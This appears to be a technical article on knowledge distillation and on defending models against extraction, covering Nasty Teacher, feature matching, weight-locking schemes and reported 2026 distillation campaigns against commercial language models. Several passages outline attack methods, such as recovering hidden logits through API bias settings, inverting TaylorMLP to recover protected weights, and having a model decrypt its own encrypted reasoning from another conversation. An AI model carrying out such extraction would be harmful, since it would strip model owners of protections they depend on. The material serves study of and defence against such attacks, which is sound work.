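# Defending a model against copying when the attacker can see its features or weights

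## Knowledge distillation, model extraction and what an attacker can see

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly for compression, because a small student that imitates a large teacher is usually more accurate than one trained on the original data alone, and it needs far less compute to run than the teacher. Distillation is also one of the main methods of model extraction, which means copying a model's abilities or parameters without the owner's permission. Most defences change the model's outputs and assume that the attacker sees nothing else. Defence is harder when the attacker can also see the features the model computes internally, or has a copy of its weights.

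### From an input to a label

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns the name of a class. Between the two lie layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers in the hidden layers are the model's features. In ResNet-18, an image network that researchers in this field often use as the teacher, the last hidden layer holds 512 of them. The final layer then turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. If *h* is the list of features, and *W* and *b* are the weights of the final layer, the logits are

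$$z = Wh + b$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this gives ten logits. They can be negative or positive and of any size, so a function by the name of softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The temperature τ is normally 1, and higher values flatten the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

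| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |

### What the wrong answers teach

The true label of a photograph of a cat is just "cat". The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, also show that this cat looks a good deal like a dog and hardly at all like a truck. According to *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the probabilities of the wrong classes reveal how the teacher generalises from its training. A student with access to them learns a little about the similarity between classes from every image.

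Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), tested how much a student can learn from a teacher's soft labels. They trained a student to recognise handwritten digits using data from which they had removed every 3. After they raised the student's baseline score for 3s, it recognised 98.6 percent of those in the test set. The student could learn about 3s because the teacher's soft labels for other digits included small probabilities of 3.

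To train a student this way one needs a measure of how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It equals zero when the two sets agree exactly and grows as they part. It is not symmetric: swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number. The standard distillation loss, the quantity that training pushes down, adds this divergence to the ordinary penalty for missing the true label:

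$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau} \,\|\, p_S^{\tau}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S)$$

Here *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the probabilities of teacher and student, the superscript τ marks those computed at the raised temperature, and *y* is the true label. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that class. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, set it to 0.9 for ordinary distillation, with temperatures of 4 or 20 depending on the student, so the teacher supplied most of the signal. (They print the two arguments of the divergence in the opposite order. Their later derivation, which exchanges KL divergence for cross-entropy because the two differ only by a term that the teacher fixes, needs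 the order above.)

Suppose that, for the cat photograph, one student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, while another also gives "cat" 0.879 but splits the rest evenly, with 0.06 for dog and 0.06 for truck. The cross-entropy with the true label is 0.13 for both students, but the divergence from the teacher is zero for the first and 0.07 for the second. At temperature 4, with the factor τ², the second student's penalty rises to 0.89. A higher temperature therefore makes training depend more on the probabilities of the wrong classes. The gradients, which are the corrections that training applies to the student, shrink roughly with the square of the temperature. The factor τ² offsets this, since the soft labels would otherwise have less influence on training as the temperature rose.

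Distillation moderately improves a student's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Ma and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a light network for phones, to 69.12 percent accuracy without a teacher and 73.11 percent with a ResNet-18 as teacher. ShuffleNetV2, another light network, reached 71.17 percent without the teacher and 74.24 percent with it. On CIFAR-10, where students have only nine wrong classes to learn from and most already scored above 92 percent without a teacher, distillation added between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

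Jandial and colleagues use this gain to define theft: an attacker has stolen knowledge if the student reaches a higher accuracy with the teacher's inputs and outputs than it could without them. The test is clear, but it probably understates what an owner stands to lose, because the student in these experiments already has all the training images and their true labels. A rival who has neither gains much more than three or four points of accuracy from the teacher.

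### Distillation from hidden layers

The loss above needs only outputs. Distillation from features began with *FitNets* (2015), in which Adriana Romero and colleagues wanted to train students that were deeper than the teacher but much thinner. Such networks were hard to train from the outputs alone, because the signal had to travel back through many layers. So they picked a layer in the middle of the teacher, the "hint" layer, and a layer in the middle of the student, the "guided" layer, and trained the student to reproduce the one in the other:

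$$\mathcal{L}_{hint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(x) - r(v(x)) \rVert^2$$

For an input *x*, *u*(*x*) is the teacher's feature vector at the hint layer and *v*(*x*) is the student's at the guided layer. The student is thinner, so *v*(*x*) is shorter than *u*(*x*), and a small extra layer *r*, trained along with the student, maps it to the same length. Training first used the hint loss on the lower half of the student, then the ordinary distillation loss on the whole student. On CIFAR-10, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61 percent accuracy, compared with 90.18 percent for a teacher with about 9 million.

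Later researchers varied which layers they matched and how they measured distance, and this family of methods is called feature matching. It matters for theft because features give a copier more information than output probabilities do. For each image, a ten-class teacher's probabilities contain nine independent numbers, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 contains 512. Romero and her colleagues could read their teacher's hidden layers because the teacher was their own, but an attacker must first gain access to them.

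### Five levels of access

A classifier discards information at each step from features to label, so how much an attacker can learn depends greatly on which step they can see. From least to most access, the attacker may see the top label, the probabilities, the logits, the features or the full weights. The first three are output access, also called the black-box setting.

An attacker who can see only the model's top label sends an input and receives the name of a class. This usually happens through a public API, which lets customers send inputs to a model on the owner's servers. Jandial and colleagues point to techniques that reconstruct a model's training data from its top labels alone. An attacker can also use the model's answers as labels for new data.

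Many APIs also return probabilities, because customers need to know how confident the model is. An owner can return probabilities for only the few most likely classes or add random noise to them. Jandial and colleagues object to the first approach because many applications need the probabilities for every class. Adding noise generally lowers the model's performance for honest users too.

Seeing a model's logits gives an attacker little more than seeing its full probabilities. At temperature 1, the logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and softmax ignores such constants. An attacker with the full, unrounded probabilities can therefore compute the logits up to that constant and apply whatever temperature suits the student. Logits reveal more only if the probabilities are rounded or some are withheld, and even then an attacker can sometimes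 recover them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered complete logits from commercial APIs that did not offer them. The APIs returned probabilities for a few top candidates and let customers raise the score of any candidate they chose, so the researchers could move hidden candidates into the top few and recover their logits a few at a time.

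Embedding services sell access to a model's features. Given a text or an image, they return a list of numbers, typically from the model's last hidden layers. Customers use these numbers for search and for sorting documents, and the provider cannot withhold them because they are the product. A customer who collects enough of them can train a student model by feature matching without seeing the weights.

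An attacker can get the weights in several ways. An app that runs its model on the phone has to store the model there, and unless the maker uses protected hardware, the phone's owner can usually get at the file. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps. Of those that used machine learning, 41 percent shipped the model with no protection. Where developers had encrypted or otherwise protected the model, the researchers still extracted it in 66 percent of cases with simple tools. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Finally, some developers publish the weights in an open-weight release, sometimes under a licence that restricts what users may do with them. Anyone who has the weights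 can run, inspect, edit and retrain the model, and can compute its features, logits, probabilities and label for any input.

Besides access to the teacher, an attacker needs inputs to feed it and an architecture for the student. Jandial and colleagues argue that owners should not rely on keeping these secret, as they sometimes do. A vendor who sold the training data once can sell it again, and large public collections such as ImageNet often serve as a substitute. Most applications take their architecture from a public model hub, and the student does not need to share the teacher's architecture. Data-free distillation needs no real data. The attacker either uses a second network to generate artificial inputs or works backwards from the trained teacher to images that resemble its training data.

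### Language models and the campaigns of 2026

A language model is a classifier too. At each step it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then the system picks one token and repeats. A customer who sees only the text sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities. The Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the meaning of "distillation" has shifted accordingly. Hinton and his co-authors used it to mean matching the teacher's probabilities, but today it commonly means training one model on text from a stronger one.

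It still matters how much of the text an attacker sees. Recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies now hide it or show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

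The large distillation campaigns that AI companies disclosed in 2026 used models' outputs, not their weights. In February Anthropic reported, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September OpenAI described, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a July operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it down. There were 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped the operation, and OpenAI linked its core to Moonshot without publishing evidence. Both companies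 report that their countermeasures now work well. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, harvested data fell by 90 to 99 percent. In OpenAI's internal tests, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how much text attackers obtain, not how good a student model they can train on what they still obtain. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that seemed effective right after distillation failed once the attacker trained the student further by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). They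 also found that data easily obtainable from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

### Where the white-box question comes from

All of these countermeasures depend on a server between the attacker and the model. Jandial and colleagues raise the question of what to do without one. Their own study is black-box, and shows how to distil from a Nasty Teacher, a model that Ma and colleagues had trained to give misleading probabilities, using only its outputs. In their conclusion, they plan to improve the existing defence and to study theft in a "relatively white-box setting", where the owner has to defend "even if the adversary gets hold of the model features/parameters".

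An attacker who has a model's weights already has a working copy. One who can see only its features still has to train a student model, and a defence can try to make that training fail.

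## What can still be defended once the attacker holds the model

Someone who already has a model's weights may still have reasons to distill it, even though the student would only approximate the original's answers. A large model can be too slow for a phone or too expensive to run for millions of customers, and a student a tenth of its size may handle most of the same tasks. The holder may also want to use the model for a purpose that its owner never trained it for or has forbidden. Anyone who plans to sell a stolen model has a reason to disguise it.

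An owner may therefore want to prevent four things: running the model at all, training a smaller or cheaper student on it, retraining it for new uses, and erasing the proof of its origin. A defence against one of these may not prevent the others. For instance, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) changes language models so that retraining them takes several times the resources, but the models still answer as before, so anyone can still train a student on the answers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a suspect model is a student of a particular teacher, which helps an owner only after the copying.

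*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from cryptography to define some of these aims precisely. It considers an owner who converts the original weights *W* into a restricted version *W*′ and releases only *W*′. In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives *W*′ and wins by computing something very close to *W*. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker wins by producing the same output as *W*′ with less computation than running it. A scheme is secure if no attacker wins with more than a negligible advantage. The efficient-inference definition has to cap the attacker's computation, because otherwise the attacker could distil *W*′ into a faster model. But the cap is below the computation needed to run *W*′ once, so the definition does not cover an attacker who distils *W*′ once and then runs the student many times,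 which is the real concern for an owner worried about more efficient students.

### A stolen file, an open release and an embedding service

What an owner can hope for depends on how the attacker came by the model.

| Owner's aim | Stolen weight file | Open-weight release under a licence | Embedding service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent running | Requires a missing part or protected hardware | Not an aim, since people release weights for others to run | The owner's server controls every run |
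| Prevent a cheaper student | Requires a defence inside the weights | Licence terms, or a defence inside the weights | Requires altered embeddings or limits on queries |
| Prevent retraining | Requires a defence inside the weights | Licence terms, or a defence inside the weights | Customers cannot edit the original but can retrain a student |
| Keep proof of origin | Proof must survive the thief's edits | Proof must survive users' edits | Proof must carry over to a student |

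Once a model is stolen, the owner can rely only on protection built into the weights before the theft, because no later update will reach the stolen file. Open releases have the same problem, and Yang and colleagues point out that if someone breaks the protection, the models already released are exposed. A licence binds users who want to stay within the law, but a thief will ignore it, and Sakamoto and colleagues note that it comes with no technical enforcement.

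Even the embedding service, whose weights never leave the server, gives a copier a great deal of information. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) copied image encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled pictures to turn an image into a list of features. They sent images to the encoder and trained their own network to reproduce the features it returned. To compare original and copy, they trained one linear layer on the features of each and measured how well it classified images. An encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images scored 79.0 percent, and a copy made with 9,000 queries scored 76.9. An encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images scored 91.9 percent on pictures of clothing, and a copy made with 200,000 queries scored 90.5. They also examined five defences and judged them all inadequate for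 encoders, partly because some depend on labels, which an encoder does not return.

Commercial services are no harder to copy. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained student models on the embeddings that OpenAI's and Cohere's flagship models produced for about 8.7 million search queries and text passages. They estimated that the embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and that a copy cost under $300 in total. On a broad set of search benchmarks, Cohere's model scored 52.8 and the larger student 47.1, while OpenAI's model scored 52.5 and its student 46.7. When Cohere's model embedded the documents and the student embedded only the queries, the score was 51.9. A customer who has paid once to embed a document collection could therefore use a student to search it without paying the service for any more queries.

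### When stealing succeeds and when a defence does

The definition of theft that Jandial and colleagues use, a student that does better with the teacher than without, has a counterpart for defences. Write *S* for the student, *T* for the teacher, KD(*S*, *T*) for the student after distillation and *M*(*T*) for the teacher after the owner has applied a defence *M*. Stealing succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{KD}(S, T)) > \mathrm{Acc}(S)$$

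and *M* counts as a defence if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{KD}(S, M(T))) < \mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{KD}(S, T))$$

A defence can reduce the benefit of distillation without removing it. On CIFAR-100, a small convolutional student network reached 58.38 percent accuracy when trained alone, 62.35 percent with an ordinary ResNet-18 as teacher and 58.62 percent with a Nasty Teacher. The defence lowered the student's accuracy by almost four points, but the student still did about a quarter of a point better than it did without a teacher. An owner who wants the model to be undistillable needs a defence that leaves the student with no gain.

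The result also depends on how the attacker trains. With the better of the two procedures that Jandial and colleagues devised, the same network learned from the same Nasty Teacher and reached 61.31 percent, which restores about three quarters of the gain. A criterion for defence therefore has to cover every procedure open to the attacker, and has to state what the attacker can see. Let *a* be the access level and *R* the attacker's data and computing resources. The gain from having the teacher is then

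$$G_{a,R}(T) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{a,R}} \mathrm{Acc}(P(T)) - \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{0,R}} \mathrm{Acc}(P)$$

The first maximum runs over every training procedure that the attacker's access and resources allow, and the second over those that don't use the teacher. Stealing succeeds if the gain is above zero. *M* is a defence at that access level if it lowers the gain while keeping the teacher nearly as accurate as before. The accuracy condition is needed because a teacher that guessed at random would otherwise count as a perfect defence.

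An attacker's gain from the teacher cannot be negative, because the attacker can always ignore the teacher. MobileNetV2 reaches 68.90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained alone, but only 3.15 percent when it learns from a Nasty Teacher through standard distillation. An attacker who tested that student would discard it and train without the teacher. The defence succeeds completely, because it reduces the gain to zero, but pushing the student's accuracy below 68.90 percent adds no further protection.

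More access never lowers the attacker's gain, because an attacker with the weights can still use any procedure that needs only features, probabilities or labels. A defence that fails against an attacker who sees only labels therefore also fails against one who has the weights.

The second maximum, the student's accuracy without the teacher, varies a good deal between attackers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters as teachers and students. They found that distillation cannot produce a better student than ordinary training if both get enough data or computation. Distillation is more efficient only up to a threshold that grows with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. An attacker with enough data or computation therefore gains no accuracy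 from an undefended teacher. A thief with a weight file, however, already has a teacher and paid nothing to train it.

No experiment can try every procedure, so a measured gain is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, show how far the usual measurements can fall short. They describe distillation as a game. The owner releases a model whose outputs stay within a fixed distance of the original's, so that it remains useful. The student then decides how much weight to give each released output during training, again within a limit. If *v*(*x*, *y*) measures how much the output *y* to the prompt *x* would teach the student, the best choices are

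$$\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{released}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{released}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

where each π is a probability distribution over outputs and η and λ are positive numbers set by the two limits. The owner makes instructive outputs rarer, and the student gives extra weight to those that remain. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, students that did this were roughly 50 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than students that trained on everything equally. They sent no extra queries and only made better use of what they had. Further training can undo a defence as well, as Javaheri and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

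### Describing the attacker

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) proposes a standard way to state what an attacker can do, written (*Q*, *D*, *P*). *Q* is the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher. *D* is the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. *P* is the interface profile, which lists what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the model's output before returning it, and what comes back. *Q* and *D* are separate because good prompts are harder to get than repeat calls, and an attacker with more queries than prompts can resend a prompt whenever the answer is wrong.

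Libon and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defence that steers a language model towards words that should harm a student model trained on its output. They used 5,231 prompts from a set of school mathematics problems. In the original evaluation, the attacker asked each question once and trained on the replies, and the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. Libon and colleagues first deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to leave in the text, which recovered much of the student's loss without extra queries. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of five defence settings. Some APIs also let the customer fix the opening of the model's reply. Starting every reply with "First" added about five more points, and with enough queries the student almost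 fully recovered at all five settings.

The same defence can thus look strong or useless depending on the attacker's budget, so researchers need a principled way to set it. Libon and colleagues propose allowing the attacker at least as many queries per prompt as an honest customer needs on average to get a correct answer, since honest customers also ask again after a wrong one. A defence that damages the teacher more must then withstand more queries. They also suggest setting budgets by what else the attacker could do with the money, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

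Their framework covers attackers who use an API. To cover internal access, its interface profile must also state which hidden layers the attacker can read, how precisely, and whether the attacker can edit the weights. The query budget no longer applies once the attacker has the weights, because the defender no longer counts the queries or processes the output. The data budget still matters, although an attacker who holds a language model can use the model to write new prompts.

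Computing power is the biggest omission. Libon and colleagues set no limit on computation on the attacker's own machines. That is reasonable for an API, where the provider can control only the queries. But an attacker who has the weights runs the entire attack on their own machines. If computation there is unlimited, no defence can succeed, since the attacker could train a new model from scratch.

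Sakamoto and colleagues therefore put cost into the definition. Their attacker has the weights and knows how the defence works, but not the private information the owner used in applying it, and has far less computing power than it would take to pretrain or distil a comparable model. If *f* is the original model and *g* the protected one, the defence has a locking factor κ when

$$C(g \to p) \geq \kappa \, C(f \to p)$$

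for every task and every level of performance *p*. *C* is the cost in GPU-hours of the cheapest strategy that the attacker could actually carry out, including failed trial runs. They wrote this for retraining. It would work equally well for distillation, with *p* as the accuracy of the student, and would let owners ask how much a defence adds to the price of a copy. For a model that is already in the attacker's hands, a higher price is probably the best that an owner can get.

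### The argument that no defence can work

There is a general argument against every defence of this kind, and it has five premises.

1. The holder can run the model on any input.
2. The model's answers stay accurate, because a defence has to keep the model useful.
3. A student trained on enough accurate answers approaches the teacher.
4. The holder can also read the model's features and edit its weights.
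5. Undoing a protective change costs less than training a model from scratch.

Under premises 1 to 3, the attacker can at least use label-only distillation, which trains a student on the teacher's top answers. These premises don't involve weights, so they also apply to an ordinary API. Premises 4 and 5 also allow the attacker to use feature matching and try to remove the defence altogether.

Contrary to premise 1, an attacker who has a model's file may not be able to run it. The owner can keep some layers on a server, lock the model inside protected hardware or, in theory, obfuscate the whole program so that it runs without revealing its workings. An obfuscated program still answers queries, though, so obfuscation only hides how the model works. Only defences that withhold part of the model make premise 1 false, and they are best suited to stolen files, since the owner of an openly released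 model has already let others run it. An embedding service can limit how often customers run the model, but the prices that Tamber and colleagues paid suggest that ordinary fees deter nobody.

Owners want their models to keep giving correct answers, which limits what a defence can change. The Nasty Teacher keeps the top answer correct and makes the other probabilities misleading, but an attacker can still train on the top answers alone. Rewording the answers does not help much either. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of defences for language models, found that students learned almost as well from reworded correct answers as from the originals. It concludes that any change that preserves the meaning of a correct answer also seems to preserve its value for distillation. This was observed in one experimental setting, with teacher and student from the same model family, and the paper stresses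 that it does not prove such a defence impossible.

An owner can escape premise 2 by deliberately making the model less useful. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and according to Javaheri and colleagues this reportedly foiled a rival that wanted to distil those skills. This makes sense where few honest customers need the answers. It protects much less once the weights are out, because whoever holds them faces no server-side filter, and Sakamoto and colleagues note that removing restrictions from released weights often costs a fraction of the original training.

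A cleverer objection is that many answers can each be accurate without adding up to a good training set. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider choose the random numbers behind each answer according to the meaning of the question and the number of similar questions the account has asked. A customer with one account notices no difference, because the answers within an account remain independent and have the same distribution as before. However, a distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts receives answers based on the same random numbers. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, every account receives an identical sequence of outputs, so a student model learns no more from fifty accounts than from one. The theoretical limit on the student's error is then about seven times as high as with independent answers, a ratio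 that grows with the square root of the number of accounts. This defense doesn't work against someone who has the weights, because it requires the provider to track each account's questions and choose the random numbers, and an attacker running the model can choose their own.

### Whether students approach their teachers

Premise 3 is the weakest of the five. It can fail if the attacker has too little data, the student model is too small, or the teacher's answers alone reveal too little of its reasoning.

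A formula that Busbridge and colleagues use for ordinary training shows the effect of data and size. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of its errors, from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the *D* term towards zero but does not change the *N* term, so a small model's loss never falls below a certain level. Distillation does not remove this limit, given the finding that it cannot beat ordinary training when data is plentiful. A better teacher may even make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues saw students improve with teacher quality up to a point and then decline, because the stronger teacher's predictions became too hard to imitate.

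Taken literally, then, premise 3 is false for a small student. This does little to protect the owner, because someone who wants a cheaper model has already accepted that it will be somewhat worse. Under Jandial and colleagues' definition, theft requires only that the student do better than it would have alone.

Students trained by distillation also imitate their teachers imperfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports image classifiers whose predictions differed a good deal from their teacher's even when they had the capacity to match it perfectly. The paper separates fidelity, which is agreement with the teacher, from generalisation, which is accuracy on new data. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's fidelity and its performance. So a student can perform well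 even if it imitates its teacher poorly. Fidelity would matter to an attacker who wanted to study the copy in order to fool the original, but an attacker with the weights can study the original.

Lack of data is a more serious obstacle. Jandial and colleagues combined one of their attacks with a data-free distillation method from 2019 and used it to train two students from a Nasty Teacher on CIFAR-10. ShuffleNetV2 reached 76.29 percent accuracy this way, compared with 91.61 percent using the real images and labels. A small convolutional network reached 26.03 percent, compared with 87.38. Newer methods may do better, but an owner whose training data is rare and private has some protection. The owner of a general image classifier or language model has much less, because similar data is easy to find.

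For language models, the most promising defence is to hide the written reasoning, but this doesn't work against an attacker who holds the weights, because the model writes its reasoning on the attacker's own machine. It can partly protect a model from API customers, since a bare answer reveals little about how the model reached it, although attackers can often reconstruct useful reasoning from summaries and final answers. In the tests that *DistillGuard* reports, removing the reasoning from the teacher's output badly hurt the students' mathematics but made no such difference to their other abilities. Javaheri and colleagues add that leaving more out would also harm honest users, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps.

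Even where premise 3 holds, copying can be expensive. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a model comparable to the original costs about as much as pretraining one, so the argument does not show that a thief can cheaply distill one large general model into another. It is cheaper to train a smaller student or copy a single skill, such as programming or mathematics. Diao and colleagues also expect distillers to pursue these targets, since they can concentrate all their queries on one valuable ability.

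### What features and editable weights add

Designers of output-level defences sometimes accept premise 4. *RAPID* (2026) describes a defence that builds a protective signal into every image a text-to-image service generates. It concedes that the defence may become ineffective if an attacker can read the model's logits, its intermediate features or the steps it takes to form an image. An attacker with that access does not need to learn from the finished images.

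Reading features, however, helps an attacker only if a student model can learn from them, so an owner can try to alter the features to prevent this. Such defences are most relevant to an embedding service, whose customers can read features but cannot edit the model. But those customers pay for features that are good enough to build on, and a student model can learn from such features too. An attacker who has the weight file can also look for an earlier layer that the owner left unaltered.

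Attacks on protected releases give premise 5 a good deal of support. TaylorMLP aims to let people run a model at reduced speed without seeing its true weights. It replaces the weights in certain layers with the coefficients of a series that approximates each layer's output. Each coefficient is an original weight multiplied by a factor that depends on a hidden offset. The scheme publishes several coefficients for each weight, so Yang and colleagues could divide one by another to cancel the weight, solve the resulting equation for the offset, and then calculate the weights. They recovered more than 99.7 percent of the protected weights in each of six models. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, at an estimated cost of 22 cents.

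TaylorMLP failed because its protection was a formula that anyone could invert. An owner might instead use training to find weights that resist further training. Sakamoto and colleagues consider this self-defeating, because the owner must find those weights with the same gradients that the attacker will use to move away from them. Their defence changes the model's structure so that running it still takes fairly little computation but training it takes a lot. In a test on a language model with 600 million parameters, the protected version never matched the unprotected version's lowest loss. To reach its own lowest loss, it needed 4.8 times as many tokens and at least 6.4 times as much computation as the unprotected version needed to reach that same loss.

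Resistant weights of this kind are the best answer to premise 5, but they do not refute it. An attacker can convert the protected layers back into ordinary ones for roughly what the owner spent on protecting them, which is worthwhile if the attacker plans several new uses. An attacker with a smaller budget, or only one use in mind, does better to retrain the protected model directly, despite the higher cost of retraining. An attacker who can afford to pretrain or distil a comparable model can ignore the protection entirely, and Sakamoto and colleagues state that no defence can withstand such an attacker. Cooperation also lowers the cost, because the first attacker to remove the protection can post the result for everyone else.

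Tracing is the only approach that can work even if all the premises are true. An owner can accept that copying will happen and still try to show where a copy came from. However, premise 5 affects tracing too, because a hidden mark in the weights is a protective change, and an attacker who can retrain the model may be able to remove it.

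## Nasty Teacher and other defences that alter a model's outputs

The best-known output-level defence is the Nasty Teacher, a classifier that keeps its top answers correct but makes its other probabilities misleading. Ma and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as the first defence aimed at distillation. It needs extra computation only during training, and afterwards the owner runs the model like any other.

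### Self-undermining training

The owner first trains a normal network and freezes it, so that its weights no longer change. The owner then trains a second network, usually of the same architecture, on the same labelled images. Training rewards this second network for classifying the images correctly and also for giving probabilities as far as possible from those of the frozen one. If *p*<sub>N</sub> stands for the probabilities of the new network and *p*<sub>F</sub> for those of the frozen one, the loss is

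$$\mathcal{L}_{nasty} = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_N) - \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_N^{\tau} \,\|\, p_F^{\tau})$$

These are the two terms of the ordinary distillation loss, with the sign of the divergence reversed. Ma and colleagues call the procedure self-undermining knowledge distillation. Larger values of the weight ω harmed students more but also lowered the teacher's accuracy more. For CIFAR-100, they used a weight of 0.005 and a temperature τ of 20. The loss multiplies the divergence by ωτ², which is 2 here, so each unit of divergence counts as much as two units of cross-entropy.

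Suppose a classifier with four classes receives a photograph of a cat. The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated at temperature 4.

| | Cat | Frog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal teacher, logits | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal teacher, probabilities | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Nasty Teacher, logits | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasty Teacher, probabilities | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

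Both teachers answer "cat", so a customer who reads only the top answer sees no difference. A student that imitates the second teacher wrongly learns that this cat looks almost as much like a frog as like a cat. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On CIFAR-10, a normal ResNet-18 gave one class a high probability and the rest very little, while the nasty version often gave high probabilities to several unrelated classes, such as bird and dog. They suspect that these false peaks mislead the student.

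### What the attacker loses

On CIFAR-100 the nasty ResNet-18 scored 77.42 percent, against 77.44 percent for the normal one. The students' accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Student | No teacher | Normal ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse of MobileNetV2 to its small size, arguing that light networks rely more on a teacher's guidance. Size can only be part of the reason, because ShuffleNetV2 is also a light network and lost less than seven points. The defence also sometimes lowered the accuracy of the owner's own model. ResNeXt-29, a larger teacher, fell from 81.85 to 80.26 percent on CIFAR-100 and lost 2.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

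The figure of 3.45 percent overstates the protection, because an attacker with labelled images would train without this teacher and lose only the 3.99 points that a normal teacher would have added. With enough computing power, the attacker can train a ResNet-18 on those images and distil from it instead, losing almost nothing.

The Nasty Teacher gives much weaker protection against an attacker who has images but no labels, and who therefore needs the teacher much more. When Jandial and colleagues gave a ShuffleNetV2 student the CIFAR-100 images without their labels, standard distillation from a Nasty Teacher still brought it to 64.41 percent accuracy, because the teacher's top predictions are mostly right.

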